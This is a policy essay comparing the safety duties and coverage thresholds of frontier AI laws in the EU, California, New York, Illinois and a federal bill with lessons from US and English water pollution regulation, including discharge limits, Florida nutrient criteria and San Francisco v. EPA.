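# Numeric limits or general duties for frontier AI safety: what environmental regulation shows

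## The kinds of safety obligation and where AI law uses each

Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, and members of Congress have introduced a federal bill. Anyone who drafts such a law can set a number that a company must not exceed, or tell the company to take care and to follow a process for finding and managing risks. Legislators faced the same choice over factories and rivers decades earlier and tried both, so AI legislators can learn from the results.

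Two examples help distinguish the options. One is a paper mill that empties its waste water into a river, and the other is a company that trains frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models (able to write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks) that are among the most capable of their time. People downstream worry that the mill will kill the fish or foul the drinking water. The worry about the AI company is that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or break into computer systems, or escape its developer's control.

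A legislator could put both under a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, judged case by case. This duty doesn't tell the mill in advance how much waste is too much. If the fish die and a fishing club sues, a court asks what a careful mill owner would have done with the knowledge and equipment of the day. Likewise, if someone uses the AI company's model to make a toxin, a court decides afterwards whether the company tested enough and whether its safeguards matched a risk it could have foreseen.

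A process duty is more definite. It requires the mill to take specific steps, such as sampling its waste water every week, keeping the results, writing a plan for spills and reporting any spill within a day. A mill that does all this has complied even if the river turns brown. For the AI company, the central step is the capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. Biologists might ask the model to diagnose a failed step in growing a virus and compare its advice with a specialist's, or engineers might test whether it can break into a copy of a corporate network. The company then writes up the results, decides on safeguards and publishes or files the documents. The major developers already keep a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and manage severe risks, and a legislator can turn that document into a legal obligation.

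With a prescribed practice, the legislator picks the method. For example, a mill must run its waste through a settling tank. An AI company must keep its model weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) on machines with no internet connection, or must have two employees approve every copy. An inspector can check this in an afternoon. But how clean the river ends up depends on the method the legislator picked, and if a mill uses a better method instead, that does not count as compliance.

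A numeric limit is a measured quantity that the regulated party may not exceed. For example, a mill may release at most 30 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, averaged over a month, but may choose how to meet that limit. Environmental lawyers call a limit on what leaves the pipe a discharge limit, to distinguish it from a goal for the river itself. An AI equivalent could bar a developer from releasing a model if more than one in 10,000 attempts from a fixed set of attacks gets past its safeguards. It is hard to say whether anyone could measure this well enough to enforce it, and no law discussed below contains such a limit.

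A coverage threshold is a number that decides who is subject to a law, without limiting what they may do. Suppose the river law applies to plants that discharge more than 100,000 litres a day. A mill that discharges 150,000 litres has not broken the law, but it needs a permit, which its neighbour at 90,000 litres does not. A numeric limit, such as 30 milligrams per litre, can look similar, but a party that exceeds it has broken the law. An AI developer that crosses a coverage threshold with one model may train the next with ten times as much computing power, as long as it carries out the duties that apply above the threshold.

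People who work on AI risk use "threshold" in two further senses. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a stated maximum for the probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills fifty people.

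Lawyers sort obligations into rules and standards. A legislator who writes a rule fixes its content in advance, so the mill's operators can read "30 milligrams" and know what is allowed before they discharge anything. A legislator who writes a standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves a judge or regulator to decide what it requires when a case comes up. Legislators writing a rule have to know enough today to pick the right number, and they will sometimes forbid harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct. A judge applying a standard can use what people have learned since it was written, including what went wrong, but until then the operators have to guess what the law requires. Numeric limits, coverage thresholds and prescribed practices are rules, and a duty of care is a standard. Process duties usually combine the two. For example, a deadline for publishing a company's framework is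 a rule, while a requirement that its risk assessment be good, if the law includes one, is a standard.

### Training compute

The main coverage threshold in AI law is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, instead defines FLOPs as operations per second, a measure of hardware speed rather than the total the statutes use. A cluster of chips that performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half as fast takes about 58 days, with the same legal effect.

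The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the chunks of text it trains on, each a little shorter than a word on average. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change in response takes about four more operations. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

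Suppose the AI company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the European threshold of 10^25 but only 60 percent of the American one of 10^26, so the model is regulated in the EU but not in California. If the company then uses another 5 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the model now exceeds that threshold too.

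Compute works well for deciding whether a law applies because developers choose the model's size and the amount of data before training starts, so they can tell by then whether they will be covered. California law requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute is weaker on verification, since outsiders can only estimate it if a developer keeps its parameter and token counts private. It is also only a proxy for what a model can do, and can become outdated.

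### Four laws and a bill

| Law | Status | Numbers that decide coverage | Numbers that define a catastrophe | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enacted 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP brings a model into the "systemic risk" class | None; the act describes the harms in words | Evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
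| California SB 53 | Signed September 29, 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | 10^26 operations makes a "frontier developer"; over $500 million in yearly revenue makes a "large" one with fuller duties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days |
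| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Much as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Closely follows California and New York, including the $500 million | Closely follows California and New York | Much as California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit |
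| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced July 23, 2026 | 10^26 operations; "large" and "very large" tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Same as California | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours; continuing outside assessment for the very large tier |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, as CSIS notes. The American thresholds have no such exceptions for models above or below them.

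California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), uses two numeric thresholds to create two tiers of duties. Under the lighter tier, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report with each release, report serious incidents, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates, must write a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for legislators, lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

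New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word when New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original article of the RAISE Act. The original had a second test, a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and she signed those on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments also added a requirement that large developers file the names of their owners and contacts and renew the filing at least every two years.

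Illinois then copied both. Law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's memo *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as one regulatory template. Illinois adds an audit requirement: a developer must pay an independent outsider to check its compliance every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

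The federal bill keeps the 10^26 threshold but sorts developers above it differently. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer is one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because the bill emphasizes spending over revenue, a start-up with $400 million in yearly revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would be "large" under the bill but not in California. The provision for adjusting these figures accurately calls them "coverage thresholds" in its heading.

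It is uncertain whether the bill will pass. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act passed, states could no longer impose their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the state laws this would target.

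### What the numbers do

The figures in the table determine who is covered or define the kind of disaster the law is concerned with. None of them limits a model's capabilities or how much risk it may carry. Nearly all the obligations are process duties. A few provisions complicate this.

The catastrophe figures are the easiest to misread, because they define a type of event rather than set a limit on harm. If a model contributes to forty deaths, the event falls outside SB 53's definition, which requires "more than 50 people", and ordinary liability law deals with it. If a model contributes to sixty deaths, the developer has a reportable incident and people will ask whether it followed its framework, but the deaths alone do not mean it broke SB 53. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would not count as a catastrophe.

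The figures also do not amount to a risk threshold, which needs both a severity and a probability. These laws specify the severity, but for probability they require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". One developer could treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of sixty deaths as material and another could draw the line at one in twenty, because the text does not specify a probability.

The duties leave a great deal to the developer. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it chooses for deciding whether a model is dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its security. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". New York's version is a little more demanding because it requires developers to describe these things "in detail". In the EU, developers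 must assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a regulator has more room to call a poor effort a breach, but the law sets no figure for how much mitigation is enough.

Reporting deadlines meet the definition of a numeric limit. A developer that takes 80 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York has broken the law's 72-hour limit, and reasonableness matters only in deciding when the clock started. Legislators were willing to set numbers here, where the quantity is easy to measure. But these deadlines limit only how long a developer takes to report.

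Safety frameworks can also contain numeric limits. All three states' laws require large developers to publish a framework, and California and New York also require them to comply with it. A developer that wrote "we will not release a model that scores above 40 percent on this test" would have set itself a numeric limit, and New York's attorney general could take it to court for violating that limit. But the developer can change the limit, and only has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep firm numbers out of the framework.

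The federal bill goes furthest towards judging results. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is a standard in the legal sense, and a very open one, because it sets no figure for either the benefits or the risk. Developers could be punished under that part of the bill for violations concerning hiring the verifier, giving it access and filing the reports, but not for falling short of the acceptable level, although regulations could make corrective action compulsory. Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion would then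 help to decide whether a model may run at all, a larger role than they have in any state law, but the decision would still rest on an official's judgement of the danger.

The remaining two forms of obligation hardly appear. Prescribed practices are few and mostly administrative, such as California's requirement that large developers give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. "Due care" appears in the California and New York statutes only in the opening findings, which impose no obligations; there, legislators wrote that collective safety will depend in part on it. Developers may well owe a duty of care under general negligence law, and New York's act expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws, but the AI statutes do not create one.

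There are two common accounts of why the laws came out this way. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS gives a more political history, in which the most burdensome proposals failed and the ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's record fits the CSIS account on audits, which legislators removed from SB 53, and on fines, which they reduced. The record is less informative about numeric limits. The committee's long list of concessions includes no cap on a model's abilities or risk, apparently because no one had proposed one.

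## What happened when water law replaced general goals with discharge limits

Until 1972, American water law set goals for rivers, and federal officials could stop a polluter only by proving that it had spoiled the water. The Clean Water Act of 1972 banned discharging pollutants from a pipe without a permit, and the permits set numeric limits on what each pipe could release. Rivers are cleaner now, but it is harder to say how much the limits contributed, because Congress was also paying cities to build treatment plants.

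### Goals for the river

The Water Pollution Control Act of 1948 left the problem mainly to the states. The federal government could act only when waste from one state endangered the health or welfare of people in another. *The Evolution of Water Pollution Control in the United States* (Andreen, 2003) describes the long procedure it had to follow. The Surgeon General first had to send the polluter two notices. If these had little effect, a board would hold a public hearing and make recommendations, and the polluter would get time to follow them. The Attorney General could then sue, but only if the state where the pollution began agreed. In court, the government had to prove that this polluter had endangered people in another state, and the judge had to consider whether cutting the discharge was physically and economically feasible. A federal enforcement official later called the procedure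 "almost an Alice in Wonderland technique". The government never used the procedure before Congress amended it in 1956.

The amendment ended the polluting state's veto over these suits but added another step, a conference between federal and state officials. Officials held 51 conferences between 1956 and 1971. Most polluters did not follow the recommendations, and one case went to court. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the rewrite of the law, described that case in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1971* (1971). More than four years passed between the first conference and the settlement. The city then built a sewage plant, but within two years the plant was treating only half of the city's sewage.

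In 1965 Congress made the goals more specific. Each state had to choose uses for its interstate waters, such as drinking, fishing or industry, and adopt water quality standards that would protect those uses. Some of the standards were numeric, including minimum levels of dissolved oxygen, but they did not limit what any one pipe could discharge.

Suppose the paper mill from the earlier example shares a river with a slaughterhouse and a town sewer. The state's standard is at least 5 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre, and inspectors measure 3. All three discharges lower the oxygen level, and so does hot, dry August weather. Each discharger can argue that the river would have failed the standard without its discharge. To win, the government has to find out what each one released that month and work out what the oxygen level would have been without it.

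Andreen calls this perhaps the most fundamental weakness of the 1965 system, and federal officials had almost no data to help them overcome it. When government auditors checked state permit files on 80 industrial plants along 170 miles of the Mississippi, they found the amount of waste for only 52. Companies could leave anything they believed to be a trade secret out of their reports, and federal inspectors had no right to enter a plant and check. By the end of 1970, the government had issued 14 notices of violation under the 1965 act. No case had gone further than informal talks, although water pollution had killed some 41 million fish in 1969 alone.

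Applying the standard to the river rather than to the discharge was not the only obstacle to enforcement. Governors could block a federal suit when the harm stayed inside their state. Polluters got 180 days' notice before any suit, and many federal officials preferred to negotiate anyway. An agency with enough staff, good data and freedom to act might have done better with the same river standards, but nobody tried that. Even so, a bigger staff does not remove the problem of tracing harm to one source. Investigators would face a similar problem under an AI law that applied only after a model had contributed to a disaster, because the attackers might have used two companies' models, a search engine and a textbook.

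### The 1972 design

The new act prohibited anyone from discharging a pollutant into navigable waters from a pipe, ditch or other fixed outlet (a "point source") without a permit. A mill that could previously discharge until someone proved harm now needed permission first. A statute of 1899 already prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit, but for decades the Army engineers who administered it had applied it only to material that got in the way of ships. In late 1970 the government revived it for industrial waste. Muskie told the Senate that this could bring in as many as 300,000 applications, which could take up to four years to process.

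Each permit lists what a plant may release and lasts at most five years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the permit, unless a state has taken over the job. In their economic review, *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century*, Keiser and Shapiro (2019) note that the permits focus on five conventional pollutants, such as faecal bacteria, and 126 toxic ones. The permits therefore cover a small selection of the roughly 33,000 chemical substances that American industry makes, processes or imports.

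Most of the numbers in the permit are technology-based limits, which officials derive from what well-run plants with good equipment achieve. Muskie explained the attraction for an EPA administrator: "He need not search for a precise link between pollution and water quality." *Land Use Controls Under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act* (2011) sets out the timetable. Factories had to match the "best practicable" technology by July 1977 and the "best available" by July 1983. By the 1977 date, city sewage plants had to reach secondary treatment, which usually means that bacteria digest the waste after the solids have settled.

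EPA defined "secondary treatment" for sewage plants by numeric limits. Over a month, the water leaving a plant may average no more than 30 milligrams per litre of oxygen demand and 30 of suspended solids, and the plant must remove at least 85 percent of each. Suspended solids are whatever a filter catches. Oxygen demand is the amount of oxygen bacteria use up as they feed on the sewage, which causes fish to suffocate. To test for it, a technician seals a sample in a bottle, keeps it in the dark at 20°C for five days and measures how much oxygen has disappeared.

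The 85 percent removal requirement keeps a plant from meeting much of its concentration limit by diluting the sewage. If sewage arrives at 200 milligrams per litre, removing 85 percent brings it to 30, which is also the concentration limit. If it arrives at 400, removing 85 percent leaves 60, but the plant must still get it down to 30. If rainwater leaks into the sewers and dilutes the sewage to 120, the plant must reach 18, unless its permit allows for the weaker sewage.

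The last step is self-monitoring. The plant's own staff take the samples and send the results to the regulator, and these reports can later serve as proof of a violation. If a month's four samples show an oxygen demand of 24, 28, 31 and 41, the average is 31 and the plant has broken the law. No one has to show that the discharge killed fish or investigate the slaughterhouse's operations to establish the violation.

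The drawback is that the limit is the same for every river. A plant discharging 29 milligrams per litre into a small creek complies even if it wipes out the trout, while a plant discharging 35 into the lower Mississippi is in violation, though it may do no detectable harm. Congress therefore kept the river standards as a backstop, requiring stricter permit limits where technology-based limits would leave the water too dirty.

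The act also kept some general goals, calling for waters fit for fishing and swimming by 1983 and no discharge of pollutants by 1985. Keiser and Shapiro call these aims "implausibly ambitious", and the country missed them. Sewage plants missed their deadline too, and nearly a third still lacked secondary treatment in 1978. But each of those plants had a specific thing left to build, and by 1996 almost all of them had built it. The program had more trouble with factories. *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate* (Reed, 1982) describes the switch away from water quality as a move to a "more workable" system, but its title suggests that the system was working badly ten years later.

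### How much cleaner the water got

Keiser and Shapiro measured the results most thoroughly in a longer study, *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality*. They mapped 50 million pollution readings, taken at 240,000 monitoring sites between 1962 and 2001, onto the entire American river network. Their main measure is whether water is "fishable". A reading fails if it is beyond a fixed cut-off for oxygen demand, dissolved oxygen, faecal bacteria or suspended solids. The fishable share rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. Their shorter review extends the series to 2014, when about 15 percent of readings failed, down from nearly 30 percent in 1972.

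That is a large improvement, but most kinds of pollution were already falling in the 1960s, before the 1972 act, and the decline slowed over the years that followed. Cities had been installing better treatment for decades, and some factories closed or moved abroad. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the act's effect by including changes that were happening anyway.

To isolate one cause, Keiser and Shapiro studied about 35,000 federal grants to city sewage plants, which arrived in different places in different years. They measured how the water below a plant changed after a grant, then subtracted the change just upstream, where a drought or a factory closure further up would show but a better sewage plant would not. Finally, they compared this difference across plants that received grants at different times, a method economists call a triple difference. They report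 that one grant made the water downstream half a percentage point less likely to fail the fishing standard, and that the effect reached about 25 miles and lasted 30 years. Half a point is small, but there were many grants, and some plants received several. Making one mile of river fishable for a year in this way cost around $1.5 million.

There is no equivalent estimate for the discharge permits. The government issued them to most plants and industries across the country at around the same time, in the early 1970s, which left no group without permits for comparison. The best study of the Clean Water Act measures the effect of its subsidies rather than the discharge limits that a drafter of AI law would copy.

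Other research comes somewhat closer to testing the limits themselves. *A Watershed Moment* (Flynn and Marcus, 2021) also compared conditions upstream and downstream of plants that received grants, and found that pollution fell only downstream of plants that the act required to upgrade. Grants without a mandate therefore seem to have done little to clean the water, although the plants that didn't have to upgrade already met the treatment standard and had less pollution left to remove. For industry, Keiser and Shapiro's review describes a study of about 250 paper mills over 14 years. After regulators fined a mill, that mill and others in the same state reported lower discharges. This suggests that permit limits do change behaviour when someone enforces them, though the study relies on the mills' own figures.

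Federal money also covered less of the bill than the size of the grants programme suggests. Grow's *Natural Selections*, a University of Wisconsin magazine article, describes the work of the economist Rhiannon Jerch, who compared cities that had installed the required technology by 1972 with similar cities that the act then forced to upgrade. The second group paid by raising yearly wastewater fees. Local governments bore more than 60 percent of the estimated $2 trillion invested in treatment plants. Congress could demand secondary treatment from everyone because many cities, like those in the first group, were already doing it, so the limit was based on technology that already worked. No available study shows what the same limit would have achieved without the grants, or if Congress had set it before the technology existed.

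### Whether it was worth the money

An enforceable limit can still cost more than its benefits are worth. If people value a cleaner river, homes near it should become more expensive, so Keiser and Shapiro looked at house prices within 25 miles of the affected water. The average grant project cost around $31 million, and the combined value of nearby homes rose by about $7 million. The ratio of measured benefits to costs is about 0.25.

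That figure leaves out some benefits, since home buyers may not know about a health benefit and people may care about a river they never visit. Keiser and Shapiro think the true ratio of benefits to costs may well be higher, but they find no clear evidence that it exceeds 1. For the grants to break even, the benefits not reflected in house prices would have to be about three times as large as those that are. Flynn and Marcus found one such benefit, a rise of about 8 grams in average birth weight downstream after a grant. Keiser, Kling and Shapiro (2018), in *The Low but Uncertain Measured Benefits of US Water Quality Policy*, reviewed about 20 evaluations of water policy and found a median ratio of 0.37.

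Those results mostly concern public spending, but discharge limits do not seem to have done much better. In 2004 EPA tightened the limits for meat and poultry plants, expecting the change to cost the industry between $42 million and $58 million a year and produce $2.6 million in benefits. The government estimated that the total benefits of federal surface-water rules from 1992 to 2017 were 79 percent of their total costs. Benefits were about twelve times costs for air pollution rules and nearly five times costs for drinking water rules.

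That gap exists partly because analysts count health benefits for air but often leave them out for rivers. It probably also follows from the design of the limits. Officials base technology-based limits on what plants can achieve, and can set them without estimating what the cleaner water is worth. Congress made the limits enforceable by no longer requiring regulators to link each discharge to the condition of the river, but this also removed the step at which someone might have noticed that a limit cost too much or did too little.

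### Farm runoff

Rain washes fertiliser, manure and soil off fields and into streams at many points, so there is no single outlet where an inspector could take a sample. The 1972 act left this pollution largely unregulated. Keiser and Shapiro say this was because Congress didn't think farm pollution was very important and because discharges from fields were harder to monitor. Farmers can reduce runoff by changing when and how they spread fertiliser, or by leaving a strip of land unploughed. Rules about these practices come close to land-use planning, which Americans generally reserve for the states. The federal government instead offers voluntary programmes with little funding.

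Most water pollutants have declined substantially since the 1970s, but nitrates, which come largely from farms, have not. Farm runoff contributes to the "dead zone" in the Gulf of Mexico, where much of the sea life dies for lack of oxygen. More than half of American river and stream miles still do not meet their state's standards. An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, describes agriculture as lightly regulated and yet a major cause of the remaining water problems.

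Sewage plants had a limit, a deadline and a grant, while most farms could choose whether to cut their pollution. The comparison doesn't show that numeric limits work better than general duties, because farmers mostly had no duty at all. A law that required every large farm to write and follow a nutrient plan, and fined those that didn't, would be a process duty with some force, but the federal record contains little of that.

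Runoff can also be controlled. *Cleaner Waters and Urbanization* (Ren and West, 2023) compares rural watersheds before and after the government paid for projects to reduce runoff, and against watersheds that got no funding. Pollution fell significantly where there were projects. The paper estimates benefits of at least four times the cost to government, a far better return than the sewage grants produced. Congress put its limits and most of its money where it could measure the discharge, but some of the cheapest improvements were in reducing runoff. Large feedlots, where thousands of animals are kept in one place, are the exception, because the act treats them as point sources and requires them to have permits.

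Legislators regulating AI could make the same mistake. A developer's published test score, like a discharge pipe, is an obvious target for regulation, and legislators might focus on it while neglecting harms that arise in many small ways after release.

### "Exceptional" rainfall in England

Many English sewers carry rain and sewage in a single pipe. The pipe can fill up in a downpour, and an overflow then releases the mixture into a river to keep it from backing up into people's homes. There are about 14,500 of these overflows, according to the government guidance *Storm overflows*.

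Companies' legal duty to limit pollution from overflows dates from 1994. Cornerstone Barristers' *Insights from the Office of Environmental Protection's First Decision Notices* explains that they must do so using "the best technical knowledge not entailing excessive costs". This wording is vague. The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), a public watchdog, understands the law to allow untreated discharges only in exceptional circumstances, such as unusually heavy rain. edie's *Sewage spills* quotes the OEP's chief regulatory officer as saying that the dispute came down to the difference between this interpretation and the one the regulators appeared to be using.

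For most of that time nobody knew how often the overflows ran. Water companies fitted monitors to them over roughly a decade and finished at the end of 2023. For that year the Environment Agency, which issues the permits, reported about 464,000 spills lasting 3.6 million hours in all, an average of about 33 spills per overflow, or one every eleven days. The year was wet, but spills that frequent can't be called "exceptional" under any definition. The monitors record only when an overflow starts and stops, not how much sewage comes out or what it does to the river. Even so, this crude count showed that practice had moved far from the watchdog's reading of the law.

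In December 2024, thirty years after the duty came into force, the OEP found that the regulators had misapplied it. It said the environment department, the Environment Agency and Ofwat, which regulates the water companies' finances, had all failed to comply with environmental law. BBC's *Government has broken the law on sewage, says watchdog* summed up the failing as too much leniency towards the companies. The OEP closed its investigation in 2025, citing significant progress.

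This case shows the risk that turning a vague duty into numbers will weaken it. In 2022 the government published a plan with targets for gradually reducing overflows. The conservation charity WildFish, whose complaint had started the OEP's investigation, took the environment secretary to court over the plan. WildFish's *New OEP reports outline a clear way forward* describes the targets as more lenient than the law already in force. A company on schedule to meet a lax target can cite that progress when asked whether it is doing all it reasonably can.

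### Florida puts numbers on an imbalance

Florida had a narrative criterion, a rule stated in words rather than numbers, for nitrogen and phosphorus, which feed the algae that turn lakes green. It prohibited changing the nutrients in a body of water in a way that caused an imbalance in its natural plants and animals. A rule like this directly addresses what people care about. But a biologist has to judge what counts as an imbalance, one lake at a time, and good evidence usually comes only after the algae have grown.

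Environmental groups sued EPA in 2008 for not enforcing the Clean Water Act in Florida. In January 2009 Benjamin Grumbles, then the agency's assistant administrator for water, determined that Florida's narrative criterion, a single sentence about imbalance, was not sufficient alone and that the state needed numeric limits. He acknowledged that the state had made substantial efforts and had applied the criterion through permits and assessments of its waters. EPA then settled the lawsuit by agreeing to write the limits itself, and it published a table of them in *Water Quality Standards for the State of Florida's Lakes and Flowing Waters* (2010). The phosphorus limit, for example, was 0.01 milligrams per litre for a clear lake with little alkalinity and 0.05 for a naturally dark one.

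Florida officials objected so strongly that EPA extended the delay before its numeric criteria took effect from 60 days to 15 months, according to Lake Scientist's *EPA issues numeric nutrient water quality standards for Florida*. In February 2012 a federal judge upheld the criteria for lakes and springs but rejected those for streams. Meanwhile Florida had written its own numeric criteria, which EPA approved that November. The state's criteria interpret the old narrative criterion rather than replace it, and site-specific analysis takes first preference, according to EPA (2012). They covered the state's lakes, rivers and streams, and some of its estuaries. Tidal creeks, headwaters that dry up for part of the year and managed canals were left for later, partly because the science was harder.

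After the decision that Florida needed numbers, it took almost four years to reach a set that EPA and the state both accepted, even though the numbers covered two well-known chemicals that any laboratory can measure. The numbers were still a goal for the water. A permit writer can use them to work out a limit for a sewage plant upstream, but they do not show which of forty farms around a lake should use less fertiliser. For those farms, the problem of 1965 remains despite the better figures.

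### San Francisco v. EPA

The 1972 act requires permits to protect water quality even where technology-based limits fall short, and this requirement led to a Supreme Court case in 2025. San Francisco's permit for a sewage plant on the Pacific contained specific requirements and two general ones. The federal government's brief (Prelogar, Kim et al., 2024) describes the general ones as "narrative prohibitions" on discharges that cause or contribute to certain harms to water quality. The city argued that it could follow every specific requirement and still violate the permit because of the state of the ocean.

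The Court sided with the city, five to four. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), the Court held that EPA has no authority to impose permit terms that make a discharger "responsible for the quality of the water" it discharges into. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion relied heavily on the history above. Before 1972, officials could act against a polluter because the river was dirty, but Congress had dropped that approach. An end-result term also provides no way to divide blame among several dischargers that share a bay.

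Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread the act, which lets EPA impose "limitations". Alito had reasoned that telling someone to achieve a result, and leaving the method to them, is not a limitation. Barrett called this "wrong as a matter of ordinary English" in a passage that Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* reproduces. People set limits of that kind all the time. It's hard to disagree with her about the English, since a discharge limit of 30 milligrams per litre also states a result and leaves the method to the plant. But the plant controls what comes out of its own pipe, and this is a better argument for the majority's outcome than the definition of "limitation".

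The ruling still allows permit terms that aren't numbers. San Francisco had also made a wider argument that would have ruled out much more of what EPA does, and eight of the nine justices rejected it. EPA can still tell a city to adopt a particular practice or maintain its pumps in a particular way, but it can't write "do not harm the bay" and leave the city to work out how.

In permits already in force, terms that depend on the quality of the receiving water immediately became unenforceable, according to Morgan Lewis' *In Yet Another Decision Restricting EPA Authority, US Supreme Court Holds EPA* (2025). In new permits, officials have to specify the steps that will protect the water, as Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority* (2025) explains. Permits can run for five years, so the last of those in force at the time of the ruling do not expire until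 2030, and it is too early to know whether the change will make the water better or worse. Much depends on who knows more about each plant's discharges. Under a general prohibition, the discharger, who understands the plant, has to work out a safe level, while under a specific limit that job falls to the permit writer, who may have dozens of plants to deal with and poor data on most of them. If the permit writer overlooks a pollutant, the permit no longer has a general term that would cover it.

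The justices were interpreting one statute, so their decision doesn't prevent a legislature from holding AI developers responsible for an end result. It is a warning to state that responsibility in the text of the law. The legislature would then face the problem that made the 1948 and 1965 acts fail, which was showing whose discharge did the damage.

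## Deciding whether a risk can be measured well enough for a limit

Before choosing between a numeric limit and a general duty, a drafter needs to know whether anyone can measure the risk. The US Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 makes this an explicit test. EPA sets a maximum level for a contaminant if measuring it in the water is technically and economically feasible. If it isn't, EPA requires suppliers to use a treatment technique, which is a method of reducing the contaminant.

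Acrylamide is a simple case. It probably causes cancer, and traces of it are present in the polymers that water suppliers add to make fine particles clump together and sink. When EPA wrote its rule in 1991, it had no standard method for detecting acrylamide in drinking water at the low concentrations that mattered. The rule therefore limits what suppliers add to the water. At most 0.05 percent of the polymer may be acrylamide, and a supplier may add at most 1 milligram of polymer per litre, or an equivalent combination. This keeps acrylamide from this source to no more than 0.5 micrograms per litre without anyone measuring it in the water.

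Swallowing a few cysts of Giardia, an intestinal parasite, can make someone ill. A laboratory would have to filter a great deal of water to find them, and people would have drunk the rest before the results arrived. Suppliers that draw on rivers and lakes must instead remove or kill 99.9 percent of the cysts. Operators check this by measuring how cloudy the filtered water is, and by multiplying the chlorine concentration by the time the chlorine is in contact with the water. Water that holds 1 milligram of chlorine per litre for 60 minutes scores 60, and a table shows whether that is enough at a given temperature and acidity. The table is based on experiments on how fast chlorine kills the parasite. A treatment technique can therefore contain many enforceable numbers, as long as someone has worked out how they relate to the harm.

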